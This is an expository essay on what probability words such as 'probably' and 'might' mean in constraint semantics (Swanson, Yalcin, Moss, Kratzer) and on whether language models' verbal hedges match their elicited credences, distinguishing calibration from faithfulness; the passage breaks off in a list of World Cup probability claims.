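# What probability words mean, and whether language models' words match their credences

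## Probability words, credences and what it means for them to match

Probability phrases, such as "probably", "likely", "might" and "almost certain", convey how likely something is without giving a number. Speakers use them, as they use "I think", to hedge their own claims. Philosophers and linguists study what probability phrases mean, and psychologists study which numbers people attach to them. More recently, researchers have begun to study whether the hedges in the answers of language models, the programs behind chatbots, match how confident the models are. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) dates the earliest papers on models' verbal expressions of uncertainty to 2022.

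Suppose a user asks a model about tomorrow's weather and it answers "It will probably rain". When asked for a number, it gives 70%. The user then asks the original question ten more times, each time in a fresh conversation, and the model answers "rain" nine times and "dry" once. The word "probably" could be checked against the reported 70%, the 90% rate at which the model repeated "rain", or how often it rains after many such forecasts. Each comparison requires some view of what "probably" conveys.

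### Credences and credal states

A credence is a degree of confidence in a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of a person who is 80% confident that some possibility holds, and so has a credence of 0.8 in it. Credences in a set of possibilities of which exactly one must be true should be non-negative and sum to 1, so an agent with a credence of 0.7 in rain should have a credence of 0.3 in no rain. An assignment of numbers that obeys these rules is a probability measure.

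Bayesians often defend the rules of probability by tying credence to betting. On this view, someone with a credence of 0.7 in rain should find $70 an acceptable price for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains. If she also had a credence of 0.4 in no rain, she would pay $40 for a ticket that pays $100 if it stays dry, and the two tickets together would lose her $10 whatever the weather. The connection between credence and betting is loose, since someone who hates gambling may refuse to bet on something she is nearly sure of. Still, it gives a credence of 0.7 some meaning beyond "fairly confident".

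An agent's credal state is the set of all its credences. If the agent considers only whether it will rain, one number specifies the whole state. If it also considers wind, there are four combinations of rain and wind, and specifying the state takes three numbers (the fourth follows because they sum to 1). Two agents can then have the same credence of 0.7 in rain but different credal states, because one believes that wind makes rain more likely and the other believes that wind makes no difference. Someone who hears "It will probably rain" learns something about the speaker's credence in rain, but not whether the speaker thinks wind affects it.

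Language models may not have credences at all. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that researchers who attribute credences to models generally mean it literally. They think it is plausible that models have credences but find the evidence inconclusive, and even if models do have them, current techniques may not measure them reliably. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, are similarly cautious and call the internal confidence in their formulas an "estimator-dependent proxy". It is therefore safer to call the 70% and the 90% elicited credences, meaning numbers that a researcher obtains by a stated procedure and treats as the model's credences.

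Two credences elicited from a model can differ without the model being inconsistent. A person with a credence of 0.7 in rain, asked ten times for her best guess, would answer "rain" every time. How often an agent repeats an answer depends on how it picks its answers as well as on how confident it is.

### Constraints and credal sets

One family of theories holds that a sentence containing a probability phrase places a condition on credal states. In the simplest version, "It will probably rain" permits every credal state with a credence in rain above one half. One half is the threshold, and the set of permitted states is the sentence's constraint. Credences of 0.7 and 0.9 fall inside the constraint and 0.4 falls outside, so "probably" is compatible with both of the model's numbers even though they differ.

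Unlike a constraint, which belongs to a sentence, a credal set represents an agent's beliefs. It is a set of probability measures, and it replaces the single measure of the orthodox picture, which many philosophers and statisticians find too precise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) illustrates the problem with a large rise in global temperature by 2080. If 0.75 seems a reasonable credence, it is unclear why 0.75001 would not be. Suppose an urn holds ninety marbles, thirty of them red and the rest blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. An agent can have a credence of exactly 1/3 that the next marble will be red. For blue, the measures in her credal set assign probabilities from 0 to 2/3, which are her lower and upper probabilities. The encyclopedia entry compares the set to a committee whose members each have a precise opinion and together represent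 the beliefs of one agent.

In the weather example, a sentence's constraint and an agent's credal set are easy to confuse because both can be drawn as ranges on the same line. The constraint of "It will probably rain" runs from just above 0.5 to 1. An agent who trusts two forecasts, one of 60% and one of 80%, and sees no reason to settle on any particular value between them, might have a credal set that runs from 0.6 to 0.8. An agent complies with the sentence by having any one of the credences in its constraint, whereas it takes all the members of a credal set to describe one agent's state. A forecaster with a credence of exactly 0.7 who answers "probably" therefore has no imprecision in her credal state, even though her sentence permits infinitely many other credences.

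Both notions apply when an agent with imprecise credences hears or utters the sentence. Her credal state is a set of probability measures, and the constraint must admit or exclude the whole set. A range from 0.6 to 0.8 is an easy case, since every measure in the set gives rain a probability above one half. A range from 0.4 to 0.8 is harder, because only some of the measures do. A rule that every measure must satisfy the constraint would exclude this set, and any theory with a laxer rule needs to specify it.

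The model in the example gave 70% by one procedure and 90% by another, but this doesn't show that its credal set runs from 0.7 to 0.9. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry distinguishes a belief from its elicitation, and imperfect elicitation can produce a spread of numbers even when the underlying state is precise, just as two poor thermometers can give different readings of the same temperature. Without evidence to the contrary, the gap between 70% and 90% may be due to the procedures.

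### Hearing a phrase, reading it and using it

To learn what "It will probably rain" means to listeners, researchers have to ask people what probability they give to rain after hearing it. Researchers can also show a model the same sentence in somebody else's weather report and ask it for the chance of rain, which shows how the model reads the phrase. To learn how the model uses "probably", they have to ask it for forecasts and see whether, and on which days, it writes the word.

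A model can understand a probability word as people do and still use it badly. It could put "probably" at 0.7, suppose that most people do the same, and still write "probably" in front of claims that it repeats ten times out of ten. A model could also use the word consistently and still mislead people. If it wrote "probably" only where its elicited credence was 0.95, a researcher who looked at the model alone would find that the word consistently matched a number, but listeners who take "probably" to mean 0.7 would underrate those claims.

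People hedge to be polite and strengthen their claims to persuade, as Ulmer and colleagues describe, and they hedge more when speaking to a manager, a teacher or a parent. Someone who is quite sure you misunderstood a paragraph may still say "You might have misunderstood this paragraph." A hedge is therefore evidence about the social situation as much as about the speaker's credence. Language models learn from text full of such hedges, so a model might write "might" because the word is common in that context.

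### Calibration and faithfulness

Calibration is agreement between expressed confidence and how often the claims are true. If a calibrated model gives each of a hundred predictions a confidence of 0.45, about 45 of them come true. Judging calibration takes many forecasts, because a single outcome is almost no evidence of it. For the model in the example, a researcher would collect all the days on which it wrote "It will probably rain", choose a number for "probably", and compare that number with how often it rained.

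Faithfulness is agreement between expressed confidence and the model's own elicited credence, whether or not the claims are true. The usual measure of it comes from Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*. It begins with decisiveness, the probability a reader would give a claim judging only by how it is worded. For an answer that contains one or more claims,

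faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − elicited credence|,

where the average runs over the claims in the answer. Suppose that readers take "probably" for 0.7. Then "It will probably rain" scores 1 against the reported 70% and 0.8 against the repetition rate of 90%. Now let the model add, with no hedge, that the wind will be westerly, and let half of its repeated answers contradict this. The second claim has a decisiveness of 1 and an elicited credence of 0.5, so on repetition rates the two gaps are 0.2 and 0.5 and the answer scores 0.65. Too much hedging costs as much as too little.

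The formula treats "probably" as a single point on the probability scale. On the constraint view, the word is as compatible with 0.9 as with 0.7, so the 0.2 deduction comes from the choice of measure and does not by itself show that the model misused the word.

Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, call faithfulness "faithful calibration" and contrast it with factual calibration, which is what "calibration" on its own normally means. A model can have either one without the other. The table shows four imaginary models that each forecast rain on 100 days. Readers again take "probably" to mean 0.7 and a flat "It will rain" to mean 1.

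| What the model writes every day | Its elicited credence in rain | Days with rain | Calibrated? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It will probably rain" | 0.7 every day | 70 | Yes | Yes |
| "It will rain" | 1 every day | 40 | No | Yes |
| "It will probably rain" | 1 on 40 days, 0.5 on 60 days | 70 | Yes, on average | No |
| "It will rain" | 0.5 every day | 50 | No | No |

The model that is certain of rain every day and right on only 40 days is faithful but badly calibrated. Yona and colleagues describe a similar thought experiment, in which a model learns from conspiracy channels and becomes very confident of something false. Asserting the false claim flatly would represent the model's confidence correctly, while a calibrated hedge would misrepresent it.

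The model that writes "probably" every day while its credence jumps between 1 and 0.5 has the opposite fault. Its credences average 0.7 and it rains on 70 days, so its forecasts look perfectly calibrated overall. But someone planning an outdoor wedding can't tell the days when the model is certain of rain from the days when its credence is 0.5, although the credences themselves would have separated them. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, give a similar example of a model that assigns 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. They point out that calibration is a property of the answers in aggregate, whereas faithfulness has to hold for each answer.

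Yona and colleagues argued in 2024 for faithfulness as the standard for models, partly because it is more feasible than calibration. To give useful calibrated hedges, a model must tell its true claims from its false ones, and models are worst at this where hedges matter most. A faithful hedge only has to match the model's own state. On the 2026 paper's account, "I am confident" then means that the model would likely give the same answer if asked again. I doubt that many listeners would interpret a weather forecast that way. They want to know whether it will rain, and if they relied on the faithful model in the second row, they would carry umbrellas on 60 dry days.

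A model's words can also be well calibrated without matching its credences. Keeling and Street cite an observation by Stephanie Lin and colleagues that a model could be calibrated simply by imitating a calibrated person. Such a model's hedges would be a good guide to the weather but not to its own confidence. When a model's words do match its elicited credences claim by claim, they are as well calibrated as those credences.

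### What each kind of study can show

Surveys of people can establish what listeners understand by "probably", and much of the work on models uses their results. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026), which trains models to hedge, takes the average human rating of each hedge as its value. But these surveys cannot show how a model interprets or uses the word. Comprehension tests can measure how a model interprets "probably", but a model can pass them and still use the word carelessly in its own answers.

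Elicitation studies supply the number to compare with the word. They can reveal that two procedures disagree, as with the 70% and the 90%, but agreement would not prove that either procedure measures a credence. Studies of model answers compare the word with the elicited credence, so an error in the value assigned to either one affects the result. Interventions change a model's instructions, training or internal workings to see whether the match improves. Yona and colleagues raise the risk in the 2026 paper that a model picks up a rule of thumb, such as hedging whenever a question mentions something obscure, and scores better without drawing on its own uncertainty. Set-valued methods replace the single number with a range for the word, the model or both. They can count 0.7 and 0.9 as equally good matches for "probably", but researchers still have to learn from human listeners where the range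 should begin and end.

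## Theory: sentences as constraints on credences

Most theories of meaning assign propositions to declarative sentences. They model a proposition as a set of possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. The content of "It will rain" is the set of worlds in which it rains, and someone who asserts the sentence proposes that everyone in the conversation take that proposition for granted. The theory that sentences constrain credences instead assigns "It will probably rain" a set of credal states, those with a credence in rain above one half, where older theories assign it a set of worlds.

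Swanson, in *Constraint Semantics and the Language of Subjective Uncertainty*, motivates the departure with two hypotheses. The first is that propositions are not enough to describe what a typical agent believes. Swanson points out that a complete list of the propositions in which the agent has high credence would leave out the agent's belief that it might rain today. The second is that propositions are enough to describe what people assert, so "It might rain today" expresses a proposition about the information available to the speaker or her community.

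The two hypotheses are difficult to reconcile. Suppose Ann has a credence of 0.5 in rain. She believes neither "It will rain" nor "It will not rain", and the same would be true if her credence were 0.4 or 0.6. If no set of plain propositions captures her credence of 0.5, it is hard to see how she could communicate it by asserting a plain proposition.

If Ben accepts "There's a 50% chance of rain", he can't keep his own credence at 0.9. He could keep it there if she had asserted only a proposition about herself, such as "My credence in rain is 0.5". Moss (2015), in *On the semantics and pragmatics of epistemic vocabulary*, cites Jonathan Bennett's similar point that a speaker who says "If he dropped it, it broke" is assuring her listener of a high conditional probability, not informing him that she has one. Swanson therefore gives up the second hypothesis and lets the contents of sentences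 be as rich as credal states.

### Probability spaces and constraints

Swanson models a credal state as a probability space, which consists of *W*, the set of all possible worlds; a collection of propositions in which the agent has credences; and a probability measure μ, which gives the agent's credence in each of these propositions. The collection contains *W* itself, and an agent with credences in "rain" and "wind" must also have credences in "no rain" and in "rain or wind".

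A constraint is then a set of admissible probability spaces. Leaving out everything but the measure, two simple entries are:

"Al is tall" = {μ : μ(Al is tall) = 1}

"There is a 50% chance that Al is tall" = {μ : μ(Al is tall) = 0.5}

The second constraint has to come from the first, because the meaning of a sentence should depend on the meanings of its parts. "There is a 50% chance that" combines with "Al is tall", which now denotes a set of measures, so the proposition that Al is tall has to be recovered from that set. Swanson's rule is to find the proposition that every measure in the set takes to 1, and then to collect all the measures that give this proposition 0.5. (Strictly, the rule needs the strongest such proposition, since every measure also takes trivial truths to 1.)

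The rule has trouble with nested sentences such as "There is a 50% chance that there is a 20% chance that Al is tall", a limit that becomes important later. The measures in the inner constraint all assign "Al is tall" a credence of 0.2, but they can differ on everything else. The only proposition to which they all assign credence 1 is the trivial one that is true in every world. No measure assigns that proposition 0.5, so the constraint for the whole sentence is empty, even though the sentence seems to make sense.

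A more immediate worry is that "Al is tall" should not require a credence of 1 from someone who hears it. As Moss notes, an agent with full credence in a proposition would bet on it at any odds, and no later evidence could lower that credence by the usual rule for updating. People who come to believe that Al is tall would not bet on it at any odds, and later evidence could lower their credence. A fuller version of constraint semantics therefore uses enriched measures, which give each proposition both a credence and a mark that is 1 if the agent believes the proposition outright and 0 if she does not. "Al is tall" can then require a mark of 1 without requiring a credence of 1. "There is a 50% chance that Al is tall" requires a credence of 0.5 and places no constraint on the mark.

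The mark adds information only if a person's credence doesn't determine what she believes outright. Someone who holds one ticket in a thousand has a credence of 0.999 that it will lose, but she may not believe outright that it will, since otherwise she wouldn't have kept it. Her pair is then 0.999 and 0. Someone who has just met Al might have a credence of 0.97 that he is tall and believe it without reservation, which gives a pair of 0.97 and 1. Philosophers who hold that belief is sufficiently high credence can drop the mark and use ordinary measures, with "Al is tall" requiring a credence above some high value. The examples below use ordinary measures and a credence of 1 for flat sentences, because the arithmetic is easier.

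Negation takes more care than it might seem to need. Swanson considers a rule that turns a credence of *x* into 1 − *x*. It gives the right result for "It is not the case that Al is tall", which then requires a credence of 0 that he is tall. But "It is not the case that there is a 30% chance that Al is tall" would require a credence of 0.7, and with 50% in place of 30% the sentence would have the same constraint as the claim it denies. Swanson prefers a rule on which a negated sentence admits exactly the measures that the original excludes. Denying the 30% chance then permits any credence other than 0.3. (If "a 30% chance" means at least 30%, as it sometimes does, denying it permits any credence below 0.3.)

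But the preferred rule permits too much when applied to sentences without a probability word. "Al is tall" excludes every credence below 1, so "It is not the case that Al is tall" would permit a credence of 0.99 that he is tall. Moss therefore gives "not" two meanings. When it applies to a sentence without a probability word, it operates on worlds in the ordinary way, so the negated sentence requires a credence of 1 that Al is not tall. When it applies to a sentence such as "Al is probably tall", it operates on sets of measures. She concedes that this makes the theory less simple, but replies that "and" and "or" already join expressions of many different kinds.

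### Assertion and belief reports

On the simplest account of assertion, a speaker advises her listeners to adopt credences that satisfy the constraint her sentence expresses. If Ann tells Ben "It will probably rain" and Ben has a credence of 0.3 in rain, following her advice means raising it above 0.5. If his credence is already 0.8, he doesn't need to change it. The constraint doesn't determine how far above 0.5 his credence should be, since 0.51 and 0.99 both satisfy it.

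Swanson thinks that this makes assertion too forceful in general. Someone who says "It might rain" seems to be offering less than advice. He rejects pairing "might" with a weaker kind of advice, because every probability word would then need its own kind of speech act. He proposes instead that speakers claim less authority when a wider range of credences would count as believing the sentence. Someone who says "It will rain" therefore claims more authority than someone who says "It might rain", because a narrower range of credences counts as believing that it will rain.

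The proposal is meant to explain some puzzling judgments about truth and falsity. In one of Swanson's examples, Red spies are hunting a gunman who has planted evidence that he is in Zurich. After finding the evidence, one of them says "He might be in Zurich", and the others reply "That's true". A White spy watching them knows that the gunman is in London and tells his own colleagues "That's false". Both replies sound reasonable. If the speaker claimed little authority, the norms for her assertion are lenient and she did nothing wrong in making it, but the White spy can still refuse to adjust his own credences to fit it.

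Constraints also account for belief reports. "Ann believes that it will probably rain" is true if Ann's credences satisfy the constraint that "It will probably rain" expresses. A credence of 0.7 in rain is enough, even if she has no opinion about her own credences or about probability. The same set of measures is therefore what Ann believes, what she asserts, and what Ben comes to believe if he trusts her.

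### Entailment as inclusion

In ordinary logic, premises entail a conclusion if the conclusion is true in every world in which all the premises are true. For constraints, Moss replaces worlds with measures, so premises entail a conclusion if every measure that satisfies all the premises also satisfies the conclusion. A single premise therefore entails a conclusion if its constraint is a subset of the conclusion's constraint.

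If "It will probably rain" permits credences above 0.5 and "It might rain" permits credences above 0, then the first sentence entails the second, because every number above 0.5 is also above 0. The second doesn't entail the first, because a credence of 0.2 satisfies "might" but not "probably". "There's a 70% chance of rain" entails "It will probably rain", but "There's a 50% chance of rain" doesn't.

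Two claims with "probably" do not entail that their conjunction is probable. Let Ann have a credence of 0.6 in rain and a credence of 0.6 in wind, and let her treat them as independent. Her credences are then:

| | Wind | No wind |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| No rain | 0.24 | 0.16 |

Adding across the top row gives 0.6 for rain, and adding down the first column gives 0.6 for wind. She satisfies "It will probably rain" and "It will probably be windy", but her credence that it will be both rainy and windy is only 0.36. This one counterexample shows that the inference is invalid. A speaker who says that each of two claims is probably true isn't committed to thinking that they are probably both true, and the longer the list of claims, the lower her credence in all of them together may be.

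A weaker conclusion does follow: "It might be both rainy and windy." If rain and wind each have a credence above 0.5, the two credences add up to more than 1, so rain and wind must overlap. With three claims, even this weaker inference fails. Suppose exactly one of three colleagues will miss a meeting, and each is equally likely to miss it. Each will probably come, with a credence of 2/3, but the credence that all three will come is 0.

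Some familiar patterns of argument also fail when they contain probability words. In an example from Moss, someone has rolled a fair die but not yet shown the result. If the number is low (one, two or three), it is probably odd, since two of the three low numbers are odd. It is not the case that the number is probably odd, since only three of the six numbers are odd. But it doesn't follow that the number isn't low. A credal state that gives each number a credence of 1/6 satisfies both premises, at least on their most natural readings, and gives "low" a credence of 1/2. The same argument with "odd" in place of "probably odd" would be valid.

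### Yalcin's information states

Yalcin (2007), in *Epistemic Modals*, reaches a closely related theory from a puzzle about "might". "It is raining and it might not be raining" sounds like a contradiction. So does "It is raining and I do not know that it is raining". Philosophers usually explain the second sentence by saying that the speaker, in asserting that it is raining, presents herself as knowing it, and then says that she doesn't. If so, the oddness should go away when nobody asserts the sentence. "Suppose it is raining and I do not know that it is raining" is indeed a reasonable request, but "Suppose it is raining and it might not be raining" still sounds odd.

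The difference is hard to explain if "It might be raining" describes what some person or group knows, because we can suppose that it is not raining and that the person or group doesn't know this. Yalcin poses a dilemma about "It is not raining" and "It might be raining". If the two are compatible, people should be able to suppose both at once. If they are incompatible, then in classical logic "It might be raining" entails "It is raining", which is absurd.

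His solution is to evaluate sentences relative to both a world and an information state, which is the set of worlds that some body of information leaves open. "It is raining" depends only on the world, while "It might be raining" depends only on the information state and is true if it is raining in at least one of the state's worlds. An information state accepts a sentence if the sentence is true at every world in the state. No state can accept both "It is not raining" and "It might be raining", because the first requires all its worlds to be dry and the second requires at least one to be wet. A state with some wet and some dry worlds accepts "It might be raining" without accepting "It is raining", so the absurd inference fails.

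Treating sentences as constraints on credences gives the same results. "It is not raining" requires a credence of 0 in rain and "It might be raining" requires a credence above 0, so no probability measure satisfies both. A credence of 0.5 satisfies "It might be raining" but not "It is raining". Yalcin extends his theory to probability words by adding a probability measure to the information state, which brings the two theories closer still. A state then accepts "It is probably raining" if its measure gives rain a probability above 0.5. The set of measures that meet this condition is the constraint that the other theory assigns to the sentence.

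Yalcin's version treats "not" more simply than Moss's because it needs only one meaning for the word, where Moss needs two. "Not" always reverses a sentence's truth value at a world and an information state. A state accepts "It is not raining" only if it contains no worlds where it is raining, which amounts to a credence of 0 in rain. The truth value of "It is not probably raining" depends only on the information state, so a state accepts the sentence whenever its measure gives rain a probability of one half or less.

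On the corresponding notion of entailment, premises entail a conclusion if every information state that accepts the premises also accepts the conclusion. Schulz (2010), in *Epistemic modals and informational consequence*, objects that this notion can't deal with reasoning from uncertain premises. "It is raining" entails "It must be raining" on this definition, because a state that accepts the first contains only worlds where it is raining. Suppose Ann has a credence of 0.9 in rain. She has good reason to be confident that it is raining but also to reject "It must be raining", since she has a credence of 0.1 that it isn't raining. In an ordinary valid argument with one premise, by contrast, the conclusion is always at least as probable as the premise. Entailment as inclusion also fails to cover uncertain premises, because it considers only credal states that fully satisfy the premises, and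 few people ever fully satisfy a premise like "It is raining" if that takes a credence of 1.

Nested probability words cause a different difficulty. "It might be that it is probably raining" requires "It is probably raining" to be true at some world in the information state. But the truth of that inner sentence depends on the state's measure, not on the world, so it is true at every world in the state or at none, and adding "might" makes no difference. Yalcin accepted this result for repeated uses of "might", arguing that such sentences usually sound wrong or seem to mean the same as the simpler ones. Moss disagrees and cites many natural examples of nesting, including George Washington's 1776 remark about a time that "must probably determine" whether Americans would be free.

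### "Either 20% or 80%"

Probability words under "or" show how much a set of measures can express and where the simple theory runs into trouble. In Swanson's example, an employer who is bad with names says that the firm is about as likely as not to hire John, or else about as likely as not to hire James. A rule that joined two propositions, each with a credence of 1, would fail here because he isn't certain of either hire. On Swanson's rule, the sentence admits every measure that satisfies at least one of the two parts.

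The rule maps "It is either 20% or 80% likely to rain" to the set of measures whose credence in rain is 0.2 or 0.8. No interval describes this set, because any interval that contains both values also contains 0.5, which the sentence excludes. The set is therefore not convex, meaning that a mixture of two of its members can fall outside it. For example, an equal mixture of a measure that gives rain 0.2 and one that gives it 0.8 gives rain 0.5. The constraint of "It will probably rain" is convex, because any mixture of two credences above one half is also above one half. The lowest and highest credences that a sentence permits are therefore enough to describe "probably" but not "either 20% or 80%".

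As with "probably", a constraint that admits several credences doesn't make the speaker's credence imprecise, since each probability space in the constraint has exactly one measure. The theory assumes precise agents for simplicity, and its proponents could drop the assumption. For a sentence to describe agents with imprecise credences, its constraint has to be a set of credal sets, each of which is a set of measures.

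"Or" causes trouble when the speaker is unsure which of the two numbers is right. Suppose Ann remembers that a reliable forecast gave either a 20% or an 80% chance of rain, but not which. If she finds the two equally likely, her credence in rain is 0.5. She can properly say "It's either 20% or 80% likely to rain", even though the sentence permits only credences of 0.2 and 0.8. Swanson answers that an agent can satisfy a constraint by treating the credences it permits as possible end states, so that if she ruled out all but one, she would adopt the one that remained. Ann does this, since she would move to 0.2 or 0.8 as soon as she remembered the forecast. But whether she satisfies the constraint then depends on her possible end states, which a single credence in rain doesn't record.

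### Rothschild's committees

We can represent someone like Ann more directly by letting her credal state contain several measures. Rothschild (2012), in *V-Expressing Credences*, does this to solve the Frege–Geach problem. If the meaning of "It will probably rain" is the state of mind it expresses, a theory must also explain what the sentence contributes to longer sentences, such as "Either it will probably rain or it will probably snow", whose speakers need not be in that state of mind. Rothschild argues that every reasonable account of reports of graded judgments faces this problem, and that modelling imprecise credences in the right way resolves it.

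Credal sets can explain differences between belief reports that a single precise credence can't. "Ann doesn't believe that it will probably rain" seems weaker than "Ann believes that it's not the case that it will probably rain", because the first is compatible with her having no view. If Ann has a single precise credence, the two reports are equivalent, since her credence in rain is either above one half or not. But if her credal set contains measures that give rain anything from 0.4 to 0.8, and a belief report is true exactly when every measure in the set satisfies the constraint, the weaker report is true and the stronger one is false. Credal sets also allow Ann to believe a disjunction without believing either disjunct. If her set contains two measures, one giving rain 0.2 and the other 0.8, both satisfy "It's either 20% or 80% likely to rain", although they don't agree on either number.

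Moss describes the approach with the familiar picture of a mental committee. "Might" requires that at least one member satisfy the sentence that follows it, and "must" requires that every member do so. This handles some nested cases well. "It might be that it will probably rain" requires at least one member to have a credence in rain above one half, and "It must be that it will probably rain" requires every member to have one.

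Her first objection is that an ordinary sentence denotes a set of measures on this account, but a sentence that begins with "might" denotes a set of committees, so another "might" can't apply to it in the same way. That would require committees of committees, and people nest probability words deeply enough to need several more levels. Her second objection is that it is easy to check whether some or all members of a committee agree, but "It's probably the case that it might rain" requires that most of them do, with each member weighted by how likely they are to be right. This weighting requires a probability measure over the committee, and an agent with such a measure looks very much like an agent with precise credences.

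### Moss's probabilistic contents

Moss keeps agents precise and finds the different opinions inside a single measure. Her theory relies on conditional credences, which are the credences an agent has on the assumption that some proposition is true. The context of a conversation supplies a partition, a division of all the possibilities into propositions of which exactly one is true, and each of these cells comes with its own conditional credences. Nested words can then apply at different levels. The inner word applies to the agent's credences within a cell, and the outer word applies to the cells:

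- "might S" requires that, conditional on at least one cell, the agent's credences satisfy S.
- "must S" requires that, conditional on every cell, they satisfy S.
- "probably S" requires that the cells on which they satisfy S have a total credence above one half.

Each rule takes a set of measures and returns another, so speakers can nest the words to any depth. When "probably" applies to a plain sentence and the cells are fine enough to settle whether the sentence is true, the third rule gives the simple theory's constraint, a credence above one half.

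In "It might be that he is probably home", the outer "might" makes a difference, which it couldn't on Yalcin's account. Suppose your neighbour teaches an evening class, and you have a credence of 0.3 in a rumour that tonight's class is off. If the rumour is true, your credence that he is home is 0.9, and if it isn't, your credence is 0.2. Your overall credence is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41, so you don't satisfy "He is probably home". But your credence conditional on the rumour being true is above one half, so you do satisfy "It might be that he is probably home". This explanation uses a single credence function rather than a set of them.

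A claim can be "probably probably" true even when the credence in it is below one half. Suppose the credence that the class is off is 0.6, and the credence that he is home is 0.6 if it is off and 0 if it isn't. Then it's probably the case that he is probably home, because the cell on which he is probably home has a credence of 0.6. But the overall credence that he is home is 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. Someone who reads the doubled "probably" as emphasis would expect a credence well above one half.

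The rule for "or" is similar. Conditional on every cell, the agent's credences must satisfy at least one of the two parts. This solves the problem with Ann's half-remembered forecast. Let one cell be that the forecast was 20% and the other that it was 80%. Ann's overall credence in rain is 0.5, but it is 0.2 conditional on the first cell and 0.8 conditional on the second. Once the rules are extended to exact percentages, she therefore satisfies "It's either 20% or 80% likely to rain." Ben ignores forecasts, so his credence in rain is 0.5 conditional on either cell, and he doesn't satisfy the sentence. Because Ann and Ben have the same overall credence in rain, no set of credences in rain can include one and exclude the other. The sentence constrains how an agent's credences in rain and in the forecast relate to each other.

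Moss's example for "or" is a fair die under one of two cups, a blue cup if the number is high and a red cup if it is low. A player looking from one cup to the other can say "It is probably even or less than four". She can't assert either part on its own, because her credence in each is exactly one half. But two of the three high numbers are even, so her credences satisfy the first part conditional on the blue cup, and she is certain of the second conditional on the red cup. A rule that admits only measures that satisfy one part outright would exclude her credences.

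The theory also connects nested probability words with the amount of evidence behind a credence. In another of Moss's examples, Eric has checked his son Liem's shirt on 800 days and found it green on 500 of them, while Madeleine has checked it on 8 days and found it green on 5. Each has a credence of 0.625 that it is green today. But Eric can say that Liem is almost certainly likely to be wearing green, whereas Madeleine should say only that he might be likely to be. Moss takes the cells to be hypotheses about how much Liem likes wearing green, and Eric has nearly all of his credence on hypotheses that make green more likely than not.

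In a simple model where both start out treating every rate of green shirts from 0 to 1 as equally likely, Eric would now be more than 99.9% confident that the rate is above one half, and Madeleine about 75% confident. (Her credence in a green shirt today would be 0.6, slightly below the observed rate.) If each said only "He's probably wearing green", their listeners wouldn't learn about this difference.

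Moss gives flat sentences such as "Jill jumps" a constraint that requires a credence of 1, and doesn't add a separate mark for belief. She avoids the unwelcome consequences by weakening what it takes to accept an assertion. A listener accepts "It is raining" if becoming certain of rain would change none of his preferences among the options he is considering. Suppose his credence in rain is 0.97 and he is deciding whether to take an umbrella. He would take it at 0.97 and also if he were certain, so he accepts the sentence. If someone then offers him a bet that would lose him his house if it stays dry, becoming certain of rain would change his preferences, and he no longer accepts the sentence. With a separate mark for belief, he could still believe that it is raining and decline the bet.

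Because of this flexibility, the words alone no longer determine the constraint. Moss imagines that Jill is standing on the roof of an office building. A few hours ago you saw that there was no safety net, and you are confident that Jill has no wish to die. If someone asks you about the net, you can say "Probably, if Jill jumps, she will die", because you have a high credence that there isn't one, and without a net the fall would kill her. If someone asks about Jill's state of mind, you can say "Probably, if Jill jumps, she will live", because you have a high credence that she isn't suicidal, and in that case she would only jump if somebody had put up a net. Your credences are the same in both conversations but the partition is different, so a listener who doesn't know which question you were answering can't tell which credal states your sentence permits.

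## Theory: rival accounts of probability words and objections to constraints

Swanson, Yalcin and Moss all build numerical probability into the meaning of "probably". The linguist Angelika Kratzer, by contrast, thought that ordinary speakers only have to rank possibilities. She wrote in 2012 that knowing what "probably" means doesn't by itself supply the quantities that mathematicians and scientists use. Her account of such words was long the standard one, but it has problems handling the word "or".

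### Kratzer's ranking of worlds

Kratzer's 1991 account ranks possible worlds by how well they fit the normal course of events. Proposition A is at least as likely as proposition B if, for every world where B is true, some world where A is true ranks at least as high. "Probably A" means that A is more likely than its negation.

Suppose Ajax, Bella, Comet and Dora are the only horses in a race, with one world for each winner, ranked in that order. Ajax is at least as likely to win as Bella, and at least as likely as Comet. By Kratzer's rule, an Ajax win is then also at least as likely as a win for Bella or Comet, because the Ajax world ranks above both of theirs. It also ranks above Dora's, so the rule counts "Ajax will probably win" as true. But the same ranking fits a race in which the horses' chances are 28%, 26%, 24% and 22%, and in that race Ajax will probably lose.

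Yalcin pointed out this fault, which linguists call the disjunction problem. He also showed that, on Kratzer's rule, anything probable is at least as likely as any other proposition, including one that is certain. If Ajax will probably win, then for every world there is a world where Ajax wins that ranks at least as high, so the rule makes Ajax winning at least as likely as some horse winning.

Kratzer changed the rule in 2012 to set aside the worlds that A and B share. A is now at least as likely as B unless some remaining B world outranks all the remaining A worlds. Under this rule, an Ajax win is no longer as likely as a win for some horse or other. But Lassiter observed that the disjunction problem remains when the propositions share no worlds. There is no world where both Ajax and one of the other three horses win, so the new rule still implies that Ajax "probably" wins.

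Holliday and Icard (2013), in *Measure semantics and qualitative semantics for epistemic modals*, offer a better repair, which requires each B world to be matched with a different A world that ranks at least as high. Ajax's single world can't be matched with both Bella's and Comet's, and neither of those ranks as high as Ajax's. The ranking therefore leaves open whether "Ajax" is more likely than "Bella or Comet", which is right, since Ajax's chance could be 28% or 90%. It does imply that "Ajax or Bella" is more likely than "Bella or Comet", because Ajax's world can be matched with Bella's and Bella's with Comet's.

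The repaired ranking validates thirteen inferences that sound valid and none of three that sound invalid, just as a semantics with probability measures does. To find a case where ordinary probability excludes something that a weaker theory of comparison allows, Holliday and Icard need five possible winners of the World Cup and four claims:

- Argentina or England is more likely to win than China or Denmark.
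- Brazil or China is more likely to win than Argentina or Denmark.
- Denmark is more likely to win than Argentina or China.
- Argentina, China or Denmark is more likely to win than Brazil or England.

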